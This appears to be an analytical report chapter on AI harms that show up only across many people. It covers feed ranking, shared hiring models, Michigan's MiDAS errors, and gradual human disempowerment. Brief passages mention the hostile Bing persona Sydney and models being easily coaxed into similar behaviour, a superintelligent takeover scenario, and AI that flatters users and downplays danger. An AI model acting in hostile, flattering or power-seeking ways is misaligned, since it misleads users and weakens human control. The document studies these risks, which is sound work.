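A business could find the missing rows by checking its agent's log, but other failures leave no mistake in any single record. A feed might show a teenager another video about dieting, or an employer might reject another applicant, even if every system worked properly. The harm becomes visible only when somebody compares many people.

Harms from recommender systems and correlated failures both show only in statistics across many people, but for different reasons. A feed may add a very small risk to each of many users. When several organisations share a model, its errors may repeatedly affect the same people, while each organisation sees a normal error rate.

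### How a feed ranks posts

Most large social media platforms rank posts by predicted engagement, which means the chance that a user will react to a post. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, describe Twitter's algorithm of April 2023, which predicted ten kinds of reaction, such as retweeting a tweet, replying to it or lingering on it for at least two minutes. In simplified form, such a system works as follows:

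1. It gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers.
2. A model trained on past behaviour estimates how likely the user is to react to each post in each way.
3. The system multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen and adds up the results.
4. It puts the posts with the highest totals at the top, records what the user does, and learns from that.

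Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. A calm news report has a 6% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.11. A post insulting the other political party has a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.04 + 0.30 = 0.34 and ranks above the news report, although the user is less likely to like it. This can happen because the company values replies, even if nobody there wants more insults.

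The insulting post might be lawful, written by a real person and harmless to almost everyone who sees it once. Any damage the ranking does would come from thousands of small differences in what people see.

### How many people does it take to see a small rise?

Suppose a platform changes its ranking, and this raises the share of users who develop an eating disorder in a year from 2.0% to 2.1%. Among 100 million users, that is 100,000 more people. But 2.1 million users develop the disorder that year, so if the change protected nobody, the chance that it caused any particular case is only about 1 in 21. Neither the users nor their doctors can tell which cases it caused.

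A randomised trial could detect the rise by giving some users the new ranking and leaving others with the old one. The standard formula for the number of people needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 0.020 and 0.021. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% (the significance level), and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real rise at 80% (the power). The trial needs about 315,000 people in each group. Because the difference between the rates is squared, a rise half as large would require about four times as many people.

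With 315,000 people per group, researchers would expect 6,300 cases (2%) under the old ranking and 6,615 (2.1%) under the new one. Chance alone typically produces a difference of about 110 cases, so a difference of 315 would stand out. With 2,500 people per group, they would expect 50 cases under the old ranking and 52 or 53 under the new one, but chance typically produces a difference of about ten. A trial of that size would probably miss an increase if the new rate were below about 2.8%.

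Large platforms have enough users for the bigger trial, and they already run randomised tests. Milli and colleagues cite Twitter's own tests, in which ranking by engagement made people spend more time on the platform. But a platform's servers automatically record time spent, not eating disorders. Outside researchers can ask people about their health, but they can rarely recruit 630,000 participants.

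### Does ranking change what people see?

Outside researchers have mostly studied politics, where smaller samples can be enough because every participant can rate how warmly they feel towards a party from 0 to 100. By contrast, only one participant in 50 would have the disorder in the example above. The best feed experiments therefore reveal little about rare but serious harms.

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then judged the tweets from both sets in a mixed order.

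The algorithm's tweets expressed considerably more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much the tweets typically vary). They were also more hostile to the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24 standard deviations, and made readers feel worse about the other side. Users rated the algorithm's selection very slightly higher overall but its political tweets lower. On politics, the algorithm seems to have favored tweets people reacted to over tweets they said they wanted.

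Asking people what they want would not necessarily solve the problem. When the researchers built a feed from the tweets each user said they valued, it contained less anger and hostility, but mainly because it dropped tweets by the user's opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the opponents were about as common as before.

### Does ranking change people?

To find out whether a feed has a lasting effect, researchers have to randomly assign people to different feeds and follow them over time. Academics ran the largest experiments of this kind with Meta, on Facebook and Instagram, around the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feed with one that showed the newest posts first. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues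 (2023) showed people fewer posts from sources that shared their politics.

Researchers ran two later experiments on X (formerly Twitter) without the company's cooperation. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid people to use either the ranked or the chronological feed. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) kept the ranked feed but used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down.

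| Experiment | Participants and length | What changed | No significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Guess and colleagues: chronological feed** | About 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, three months | Less time on the platforms, more political and untrustworthy content | Polarisation, political attitudes |
| **Nyhan and colleagues: fewer like-minded sources** | About 23,000 on Facebook, three months | Less content from like-minded sources | Polarisation, extremity of views, belief in false claims |
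| **Gauthier and colleagues: ranking switched on** | 1,206 on X, seven weeks | More engagement, more conservative views on several issues | Polarisation, party loyalty, wellbeing |
| **Gauthier and colleagues: ranking switched off** | 3,759 on X, seven weeks | Nothing | All of the above |
| **Piccardi and colleagues: hostile posts moved down** | 727 on X, seven days | Feelings towards the other party 2.1 points warmer out of 100 | Engagement, emotions after the experiment |
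| **Piccardi and colleagues: hostile posts moved up** | 529 on X, seven days | Feelings 2.5 points colder | Engagement, emotions after the experiment |

The null results deserve as much weight as the others. The Meta experiments were large, lasted for months and took place during a bitter election, when one might expect a feed to matter most. A third experiment in the same project removed reshared posts and also did not change political attitudes, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*. These results are strong evidence against the idea that Americans would soon think better of their political opponents if companies switched off the ranking.

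Milli and colleagues also cite studies in which viewers often reached extreme YouTube videos through subscriptions or links on other sites. These findings weakened many people's earlier fear that YouTube's recommendations led viewers towards such videos.

Still, a ranked feed's effect can persist after the ranking is switched off. Gauthier and colleagues propose this to explain the difference between their two groups. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 25.2% of those switched to the ranked feed thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The ranked feed also led people to follow conservative activists. People who follow such accounts still see their posts in a chronological feed, so switching off the ranking may come too late to make a difference.

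This explanation fits the Meta results too, but it isn't the only one. The effects on X come from people who had been using the chronological feed. They made up only 24% of participants and had chosen that feed over X's default, so they may be more easily influenced by a ranked feed than other users. The experiment randomly assigned people's new feed but not their old one, so it can't rule this out. It also covered only one platform, in the summer of 2023.

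Piccardi and colleagues came closer to testing whether users would notice a change. In the group with fewer hostile posts, the extension moved an average of 85 of these posts a day further down the feed. When the researchers asked all participants, including those whose feeds they had not changed, 74.2% reported no effect on their experience of X. The others guessed at changes the researchers had not made.

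The researchers equate a two-point shift with about three years of growth in hostility between American parties. But the true effect of moving posts down could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 points, and nobody knows how long it lasted. Participants reported less anger while scrolling but not in the survey afterwards.

None of these experiments could measure how ranking affects what people write. If hostile posts get more replies, politicians and journalists may learn to write more of them, and their followers will see these posts even in a chronological feed. Changing the feeds of a few thousand people leaves this influence in place for both the treatment and control groups. Measuring it would require changing the ranking for whole communities, which only the platforms or a government could arrange.

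### When leaks and trials make the harm visible

A harm that takes statistics to detect can still become famous. In 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* published internal Facebook research on Instagram and teenagers. One slide summarized a survey with the claim that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. The claim was as easy to repeat as a chatbot's insult, and it spread around the world. Meta objected that the figure referred only to girls who already had such issues, a qualification many people left out when they repeated the claim.

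Ortutay (2026) reports in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* that state attorneys general investigated after the newspaper's articles appeared, and that their investigation led to a lawsuit in 2023. Meta settled with 47 states in August 2026, a week into the trial, agreeing to pay $17 billion and make changes such as daily time limits for children.

Two juries had already decided against Meta in March. A Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she became addicted to social media as a child, finding that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming her. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that a New Mexico jury had found the day before that Meta's platforms harm children's mental health and safety, and set a penalty of $375 million. Meta has appealed against the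 Los Angeles verdict and said it would appeal against the New Mexico one.

Thousands of similar lawsuits remain. A second Los Angeles trial was about to test the claims of two more teenagers, but Meta settled with both by 30 October, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial* reports that Snap, the last defendant, also settled. In October, a New Mexico judge imposed a much larger penalty of $25 billion on Meta in a different kind of case, about what the company told users about privacy and hate speech.

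These outcomes count against the claim that the public and the courts overlook failures without a quotable output. Social media companies have lost at trial and paid billions, while no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury by late October 2026. But it took leaked research, former employees' testimony and identifiable young plaintiffs to make the harm prominent and get those results. These supplied some of what a chatbot transcript can provide, such as quotable evidence and a known victim.

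The verdicts also don't measure the harm from ranking. US law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the lawyers in Los Angeles focused on design features such as autoplay and endless scrolling. The jury had to decide whether these products had harmed one woman, but not how many other people they had harmed or whether a different ranking would have helped her.

### How a shared model concentrates errors

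Correlated failures can escape notice even when individual errors are large and frequent. Suppose everyone seeking a certain kind of job applies to the same ten employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants.

If the employers make their errors independently, the chance that all ten reject the same qualified person is 0.3 to the tenth power, or about 6 in a million. If they all use the same model and it treats a person's application the same way each time, any qualified person rejected by one employer will be rejected by all ten.

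| Per 100,000 qualified applicants | Ten independent judgements | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong rejections in total** | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| **Applicants with no wrong rejection** | about 2,800 | 70,000 |
| **Applicants wrongly rejected by all ten** | about 0.6 | 30,000 |

Both columns contain the same number of errors, but in the second they all fall on the same 30,000 people. An employer that checked its own decisions would find an error rate of 30% in either case, and so would a regulator that audited the ten employers one at a time. Someone would have to follow the same applicants from employer to employer to see the difference. The applicants may conclude after ten rejections that they aren't good enough.

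Having two vendors instead of one doesn't solve the problem. If five employers use one model, the other five use another, and the two models err independently, 9% of qualified applicants will be rejected by both. Those 9,000 people will still get no offer from any employer.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) proposes measuring this by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. A ratio of 1 means shared failures are no more common than expected by chance. In the example with one model, the ratio is about 50,000.

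In their experiments, training separate systems on the same data reliably increased shared failures. Results were mixed for systems built on the same foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks, and depended on how the researchers had adapted the model. Two companies that buy from the same AI developer may therefore share fewer or more errors than one would expect.

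Assuming that human recruiters decide independently gives the calculation a useful baseline, but it understates how often they reject the same applicants. Ten recruiters who all distrust a gap in a CV or a foreign accent will reject many of the same people without any software. To show that a shared model has increased this overlap, researchers would have to compare its pattern of rejections with that of the human recruiters before it, and few employers have kept suitable records.

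### Can a more accurate model lead to worse hiring?

The example assumed that the shared model was no better than the judgements it replaced, but companies usually buy such a model because they expect it to be better. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that employers' decisions can still get worse on average when every employer adopts the more accurate model.

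In an example with invented numbers, two firms each want to hire one person, and they toss a coin to decide which chooses first. One applicant is outstanding. Each firm has a recruiter who spots this applicant half the time, independently of the other firm's recruiter. A program available to both firms spots the applicant 70% of the time. A recruiter or program that misses the outstanding applicant ranks them far down the list.

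If both firms use the program, the outstanding applicant is hired 70% of the time, because when the program misses the applicant, both firms make the same mistake. If both rely on recruiters, the first firm hires the applicant 50% of the time and the second catches half of the cases the first missed, so the applicant is hired 75% of the time.

The firms will still choose the program. This table shows the chance that a firm hires the outstanding applicant, depending on what it and its competitor do.

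| | Competitor uses the program | Competitor uses a recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses the program** | 35% | 52.5% |
| **Firm uses a recruiter** | 32.5% | 37.5% |

The firm does better with the program whatever its competitor does. But when both firms use it, each has a 35% chance instead of 37.5%. A firm that tested the program against its own recruiter would correctly find that the program was more accurate, so it would never see the loss in its own figures.

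Kleinberg and Raghavan show that losses can occur under realistic conditions even without a sudden breakdown in the shared tool, which had been the more familiar worry. They do not claim that this always happens. In the example, a program that was right 80% of the time would beat the two recruiters together.

Later work suggests that the average loss is often small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how much worse a hiring market can become when everyone acts in their own interest. It concludes that monoculture, in which everyone uses the same algorithm, poses no grave risk to overall welfare in the markets it models, but it leaves the question open for other models of monoculture.

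*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that a shared system can be more accurate than many separate ones. It could, for example, combine the judgements of several algorithms before giving every employer the same answer. In simulations, a combined system did best, separate algorithms came a close second, and a single ordinary algorithm was further behind. On this account, one shared model does worse because it uses too little information, and sharing itself does no damage.

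This is a good reply to the claim that shared models lower the average quality of decisions, but it is less helpful to the people the shared model misjudges. Suppose a combined system wrongly rejects only 10% of qualified applicants. Compared with the ten independent employers, it reduces wrong rejections from 300,000 to 100,000 but raises the number of people rejected by every employer from less than one to 10,000. Someone who cares about the total number of errors will prefer the combined system, but someone who thinks every qualified person should have a fair chance with at least one employer may not.

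### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

Combining several models, or buying from different vendors, helps most when the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether they do, using more than 350 models, two public sets of test results and a CV-screening task.

The main measure is how often two models choose the same wrong answer on questions that both get wrong. It leaves out questions that both get right because two good models will often agree on those. On a question with four options, two models that picked a wrong answer at random would agree a third of the time. In one set of test results, the models agreed 60% of the time when both were wrong.

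Errors were more strongly correlated between models that shared a developer or underlying design. The correlation was also stronger between accurate models, including those from different companies. An employer that switched from one leading model to another might therefore reject many of the same people.

Some of this agreement may have a harmless explanation. When one wrong answer is closer to the truth than the others, any competent model or person that makes a mistake will probably choose it. The paper acknowledges that its measure treats all wrong answers alike.

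The finding also doesn't mean that better models shut more people out. If models improve until they misjudge only 2% of applicants, at most 2,000 in 100,000 can be wrongly rejected everywhere, however closely the models agree. But a second opinion becomes less useful as errors converge. Companies often use one language model to check another's work, and if both tend to make the same mistakes, the check will miss many of them.

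### Forty thousand accusations in Michigan

A single public office can make the same mistake thousands of times, as Michigan's unemployment agency did after introducing a system called MiDAS in October 2013. MiDAS compared people's benefit claims with their employers' records and could accuse claimants of fraud without anyone on staff looking at the case.

One of its faults was that it could take the wages an employer reported for a whole quarter and spread them evenly over the weeks. Someone who earned $6,000 between January and mid-February, then lost the job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned about $460 a week for all 13 weeks, including the weeks they claimed to be unemployed.

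MiDAS then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person had stopped using. If the person didn't answer within ten days, MiDAS could treat the silence as an admission. The state demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and collected the money from people's wages and tax refunds.

When the state later reviewed 40,195 fraud findings that MiDAS had made by itself, it concluded that 85% of them, about 34,000, were wrong. It also reviewed 22,589 findings in which staff had played some part, and 44% were wrong. Human involvement roughly halved the error rate but was far from an adequate safeguard.

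The victims had good reason to complain, since an accusation of fraud is much harder to overlook than a slightly worse interest rate. But each accusation concerned one person's wages in particular weeks, and to outsiders it looked like an ordinary dispute between a claimant and an office. Lawyers who represented many claimants noticed the pattern because they saw the same unexplained accusation repeatedly. A federal lawsuit and newspaper reports followed in 2015, and that year the agency stopped letting the software make fraud findings alone. Michigan agreed to a $20 million settlement in 2022.

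The MiDAS case is relevant to how people discover AI mistakes. It provides little evidence of how often AI makes them, because MiDAS mostly applied fixed rules and was much simpler than a modern language model. As in Arkansas, only the agency held all the records, and outsiders with a much smaller collection of cases forced it to examine them. A claimant with a good lawyer could win an appeal without anybody learning that the same fault had affected thousands of others.

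### The outages of November 2026

People can also see a common cause where there is none. In November 2026, failures occurred in quick succession at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency. Email stopped working, banking was delayed and aeroplanes could not take off for hours. The headline of Mathis (2026), *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*, named AI as the suspected cause.

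The evidence that the outages shared an AI cause was poor. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes problems that seemed to come from routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions. Microsoft partly blamed a failure during a server upgrade. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were connected or that criminals had caused them. Governments have reasons to calm people down, and finding no sign of a link within a few days does not prove that none existed. But those who claimed a link had little evidence except the timing.

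Timing is weak evidence because random events often come in clusters. Suppose organisations this prominent average two newsworthy outages a week, entirely by chance. Nearly three of the 52 weeks in a typical year would then contain five or more. After the first few outages, reporters are also more likely to cover one they would have ignored in a quiet month.

AI may have contributed indirectly. Grantham-Philips and colleagues explain that AI tools are finding many new security flaws, and organisations are racing to fix them before hackers can exploit them. Hurried fixes can themselves cause breakdowns. If this happened in several places at once, the outages had the same indirect cause, but they were not a correlated failure like the one in the hiring example, where one model makes the same mistake for everybody.

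To tell these possibilities apart, investigators would need the technical history of each outage. They would look for a supplier, model or faulty patch that several outages had in common, then check whether organisations without it had stayed online. Finding failures in a feed or a hiring model requires the same kind of comparison across many cases.

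## Can slow social change count as an AI failure, and who would notice it?

After an outage, investigators know roughly when it started and which systems stopped working. A gradual shift of power has no such starting point, and it can happen while every AI system does exactly what its owner wants. Whether such a shift counts as an AI failure depends partly on whether a failure has to involve a malfunction.

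### Bad outcomes without a malfunction

Analysts often divide the risks from AI into misuse, where someone uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) add structural risk, where a technology changes the situation so that even competent, well-meaning people are under pressure to make dangerous choices.

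Their example is the outbreak of the First World War. European armies mobilised by rail, on interlocking timetables that forced governments to decide quickly and to mobilise fully or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this pressure helped start and widen a war that resulted largely from defensive decisions. Nobody misused the railways, and the trains ran as intended. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered.

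AI could create similar pressure. If it helped one nuclear power find another's hidden submarines and missiles, the threatened country might escalate first in a crisis for fear of losing its ability to retaliate. The fighting that followed might not involve any AI. This structural failure would be sudden, so structural risks are not always slow.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask whether changing one person's behaviour would have made much difference to the risk. They suggest that it may be more useful to ask why an avalanche's slope was so steep than what set off the snow. They apply this to a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car's vision system, which commentators first blamed, had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned that braking off because they feared that, if oversensitive, it would make the car look bad beside competitors'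 cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit, and this pressure came to public attention only after the fatal crash.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* reproduces the OECD's definition of an AI incident, which covers harm that results directly or indirectly from the "development, use or malfunction" of a system. Because the definition includes "use", slow social change can in principle qualify without any malfunction. Someone would still have to show that harm occurred and trace it to AI.

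### Catastrophes that build up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) makes a related distinction between two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning one that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its potential to thrive. On the decisive hypothesis, the cause would be an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

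Suppose that faked videos teach people to distrust official announcements while automated fraud weakens the banks. A cyberattack that the country could once have handled then causes a bank run, because people ignore the government's assurances. An incident report would date the failure to the cyberattack that triggered it and leave out the earlier distrust and fraud, which did most to cause it.

Kasirzadeh leaves it to other work to determine how much disruption would be too much. Small shocks can make a society stronger, as when a wave of fraud leads banks to improve their checks. A growing list of AI harms is therefore not enough to show that a collapse is getting closer.

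### How people could gradually lose influence

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slow loss of human influence that doesn't require AI systems to plot against anyone. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But these institutions also need people's work, taxes and cooperation, which gives them a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content.
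3. AI weakens that need. Companies and governments that insist on human workers and human approval risk losing to competitors that don't. As people become less necessary, their deliberate influence weakens too, since a strike achieves little if AI can do the strikers' work.
4. Institutions already reward some behaviour that harms people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
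5. Losses in one area lead to losses in others. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, which bring it looser rules and more profit.
6. Eventually people can no longer command resources or affect what happens, and even their survival may be in doubt.

Workers' pay has made up about 60% of the US economy for over a century. If AI did most of the work, much of that money would stop going to workers, and companies would have less reason to produce what workers want.

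Governments depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even dictators need security forces, whose members can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to states funded by oil, which depend less on taxing their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Automated surveillance and policing could also make protest less effective.

Cultures have needed people to pass them on, so a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now write and spread material themselves, which weakens this limit. Kulveit and colleagues give Sydney, the hostile Bing persona, as an early example. Users posted its replies, the posts entered the training data for later models, and other companies' models were easy to coax into similar behaviour. Kulveit and colleagues consider the actual harm small, but the episode shows that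 a quotable output can contribute to a slow change that few of the people sharing it are thinking about.

Ordinary chatbot use could contribute as well. Sharma and colleagues studied Claude users who let the chatbot make personal decisions for them. They suggest that if people working with AI in this way produce work that no longer reflects human values, but produce it faster than people working alone, competition will favour them. More and more important work would then express values that people do not hold.

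### Would owners and voters keep control?

Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, objects that wages are not people's only source of income. Even if AI did all the work, some people would still own companies and other assets, could have AI invest for them, and could tax whatever AI systems earned. Davidson expects wealth and power to become very concentrated, but to remain with humans.

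Kulveit and colleagues answer with an example from the writer Beren Millidge. England's landed aristocracy began the Industrial Revolution with most of the advantages, yet lost power to entrepreneurs who owned the new sources of wealth. David Duvenaud, a co-author, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that kings had similarly gone from absolute power to being figureheads. These comparisons show that owners and rulers can lose control, but they lost it to other people. The change wasn't always gradual either, since Charles I was executed after losing a civil war.

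Taxing AI has a drawback too. The payments it funds would protect citizens' income but make them rely more heavily on the state, which faces the same pressure as companies to replace people. If the government cut the payments, citizens couldn't fall back on wages, and threatening to stop paying tax wouldn't work because the government would no longer depend on that money.

Elections might continue, but politicians could come to rely on AI to advise them, draft laws and explain existing ones. Voters would then be electing politicians who can't properly assess the decisions they approve. Davidson doubts that this would disempower the politicians themselves, because only a few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful countries. If their AI systems were truthful, these leaders would receive a warning and could coordinate.

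This is a good objection to the claim that all humans would lose power, but it offers little comfort to anyone outside that small group. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) uses a mathematical model to make a similar point. If AI remains a tool, everyone else's security depends on how much the people who control it care about them. Laws could help, but they may not last unless an AI system loses a lot by breaking them, relative to what it can produce. In one version of the model, people can stay secure even if AI systems care about them imperfectly, as long as AI makes people more productive as fast as AI itself improves.

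### Can anyone test the argument?

Davidson also complains that the argument is too abstract. It assumes that competition is stronger than people's wish to keep control, but does not estimate how strong either is. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes a similar complaint from a sociologist's perspective about the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, which include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse and none that limits the damage. People who feel threatened by AI may organise against it, and the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a political upheaval before anyone builds it.

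Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, including special taxes on AI and laws that require human oversight. They expect competition to weaken these measures, because the more a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it. That is plausible, but many costly labour and environmental rules have lasted.

Estimates of the danger differ widely. Kulveit and colleagues quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who sees a 50% chance that humanity will gradually hand control to advanced AI in a way that ends in extinction. Davidson guesses that universal disempowerment after developers have solved the technical problem of aligning AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. They are judging different scenarios, and neither derives an estimate from data.

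Researchers could still test parts of the argument. If governments listen to citizens because they need tax revenue, governments that come to rely on AI profits should become less responsive than similar ones that don't. Oil revenue is a partly comparable case, and the evidence from it is mixed. Norway has large oil revenues and remains a democracy, though it was already one when it found the oil and still taxes its citizens. Today's democracies would also start with established institutions, which gives some reason to hope that they would last.

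### Might people be better off?

People can lose influence while growing richer. Suppose an economy grows from 100 to 200 while workers' share of it falls from 60% to 40%. Workers' income rises from 60 to 80, making them a third richer, although the economy depends on them less. Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of outcome relative disempowerment and accept that it could bring prosperity, less crime and better public services. They still consider it an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct most of its resources.

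Davidson thinks handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good, since human decision-makers are often selfish, closed-minded or incompetent. A claimant wrongly refused a benefit may care more about getting the right answer than about getting it from a person. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that assessing such a change requires value judgements about which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count. It uses "permanent disempowerment" only for cases in which people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. By that definition, a country that can take its decisions back from AI is not permanently disempowered, however many it has handed over.

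A slow change should also leave time to respond, and Davidson argues that people will understand the problem better once it begins, but this assumes that they notice it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that subtle reductions in human control might go unnoticed until people have already given up their authority. Davidson also describes a world in which people prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down the danger. This fits the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which participants trusted the flattering chatbot more.

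### Slow violence

*Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* (Nixon, 2011) explains why some serious harm attracts little attention. Slow violence is harm that happens gradually and out of sight, spread across time and space, so people often don't regard it as violence. Nixon's examples include deforestation and pollution left by wars. News outlets favour violence that is "event focused, time bound, and body bound", meaning that it happens in one place, at one time, to people with visible injuries.

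One disaster can cause both sudden and slow harm. HVL's *Rob Nixon* summarises Nixon's discussion of Bhopal, the Indian city where toxic gas from a Union Carbide factory killed thousands of people in 1984. The leak happened on a specific date, but the pollution continues to affect residents decades later.

*Artificial intelligence and its 'slow violence' to human rights* (Teo, 2025) applies the idea to AI and describes damage at three levels. First, individuals find it harder to understand what an AI system did to them and to hold anyone responsible, which human rights are supposed to help them do. Second, the reasons for particular rights, such as privacy and freedom of thought, become less secure. Third, even human dignity, the broadest foundation of these rights, may not cover some of the new problems. Only the damage to individuals could easily produce an incident report, because no one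 can photograph or screenshot a set of legal ideas that no longer works.

Three things make it hard to report a gradual loss of influence as an incident:

- It has no date. If a benefits agency automates another five of every 100 decisions each year, staff will make only 40 of every 100 after 12 years, but no single year will look like a turning point.
- It has no single victim. Everyone's vote might count for slightly less, and nobody could show a court or a reporter a personal injury.
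- People may not agree on a baseline. Companies and wealthy donors influenced governments long before AI, so critics can reasonably ask how much influence ordinary citizens had to lose.

The people who suffer slow harm often notice it. Uneven Earth's *Slow violence* (2021) reports researcher Thom Davies's point that "out of sight" is a relative term. The people in Arkansas who lost hours of home care knew at once that their lives had become harder, though they could not yet prove why. Claimants, junior staff and others who deal with an institution every week may therefore be best placed to notice gradual change from AI.

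Officials may be less likely to notice. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) treats short-sighted policymaking as contributing to gradual disempowerment. A minister who has to answer for a scandal this week has little reason to work on a trend that will matter in 15 years.

### What could be measured instead?

Detecting gradual change requires regular measurements, preferably starting before the change does. Kulveit and colleagues propose several indicators, including labour's share of income and the proportion of major company decisions that AI systems make. The table includes some of their suggestions and others that follow from the argument.

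| Indicator | What a change could mean | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| **Labour's share of income** | The economy depends less on people's work | Trade, monopolies and weaker unions can also lower it |
| **Share of tax revenue that comes from work** | The government depends less on workers | Governments also change tax rates for unrelated reasons |
| **Share of official decisions made without a person** | Officials have less say over individual cases | A person who approves everything the software suggests still counts |
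| **Concentration of computing power** | Fewer companies or countries control advanced AI | Owners may rent it out cheaply, or few people may have access despite many owners |
| **Share of popular articles, songs and videos made mainly by AI** | People have less influence over culture | Many works mix human and AI contributions |

Labour's share of income in the United States stayed at about 60% for so long that a large, lasting fall would stand out, although economists would still have to work out how much of it AI had caused. Wages are a worse warning sign because they could look reassuring at first. In a simplified scenario from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them.

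The share of decisions made without a person is closer to what the argument is about, but it is easier to manipulate. In Michigan, many fraud findings were wrong even though staff had played some part in them. An agency that counted such findings as human decisions would have overstated how much control its staff had. A better measure would also record how often staff overrule the software, how long they spend on each case, and how often appeals succeed.

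No indicator can show whether a change is welcome. Kulveit and colleagues say that distinguishing AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence is an open research question. A doctor who uses AI to read scans may have more time for difficult decisions, or may sign whatever the system produces. The hospital would report the same level of AI use in either case.

### Jobs are slow but not unnoticed

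The effect of AI on jobs is the clearest example of how slow change can still be noticed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe list labour displacement as a structural risk, and it could take decades. Yet in the study by Allaham and colleagues, job losses belong to the category of AI harm that American newspapers covered most.

Job losses are easy to report. A dismissed worker knows the date and can describe what happened, companies announce how many people they are laying off, and governments publish employment figures every month. Most readers also have a job or depend on someone who does. A slow change can therefore get plenty of attention if it produces steady events and statistics, even without quotable AI output.

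Parts of the same change are much harder to notice. A company can stop hiring junior staff without dismissing anyone, and the people it would have hired never learn that the jobs might have existed. Students may avoid a profession because they expect AI to take it over. Kulveit and colleagues count this among the pressures that speed up automation. A union may stop threatening to strike because its members have become easy to replace.

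Coverage of layoffs can also miss the loss of leverage, which worries Kulveit and colleagues most. Government payments could make up for lost income, but they could also make the loss of leverage worse.

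## Did lawmakers follow the chatbot incidents?

To protect workers' leverage, governments would have to act before most people noticed it declining, but legislatures more often act after a harm is well known. Two ideas from political science help explain why, and both may apply to the chatbot laws that at least 14 US states have passed since the start of 2025.

### How news and disasters set the agenda

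Agenda-setting is the idea that news coverage influences which issues people think are important, even when it doesn't change their opinions on those issues. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw introduced it in a 1972 paper about the 1968 presidential campaign. They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which problems the government should concentrate on, and measured how much coverage each issue received in the news available to them. The correlation between the voters' priorities and the amount of coverage was about 0.97.

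That is less impressive than it sounds, because it compares only five broad issues. It also can't show whether the coverage shaped the voters' concerns or both reflected what was happening in the country. Shanto Iyengar and colleagues tested whether coverage shapes concerns in 1982 by editing television news. People who watched bulletins with extra stories about weaknesses in American defence for a week came to consider defence more important than viewers of other bulletins did.

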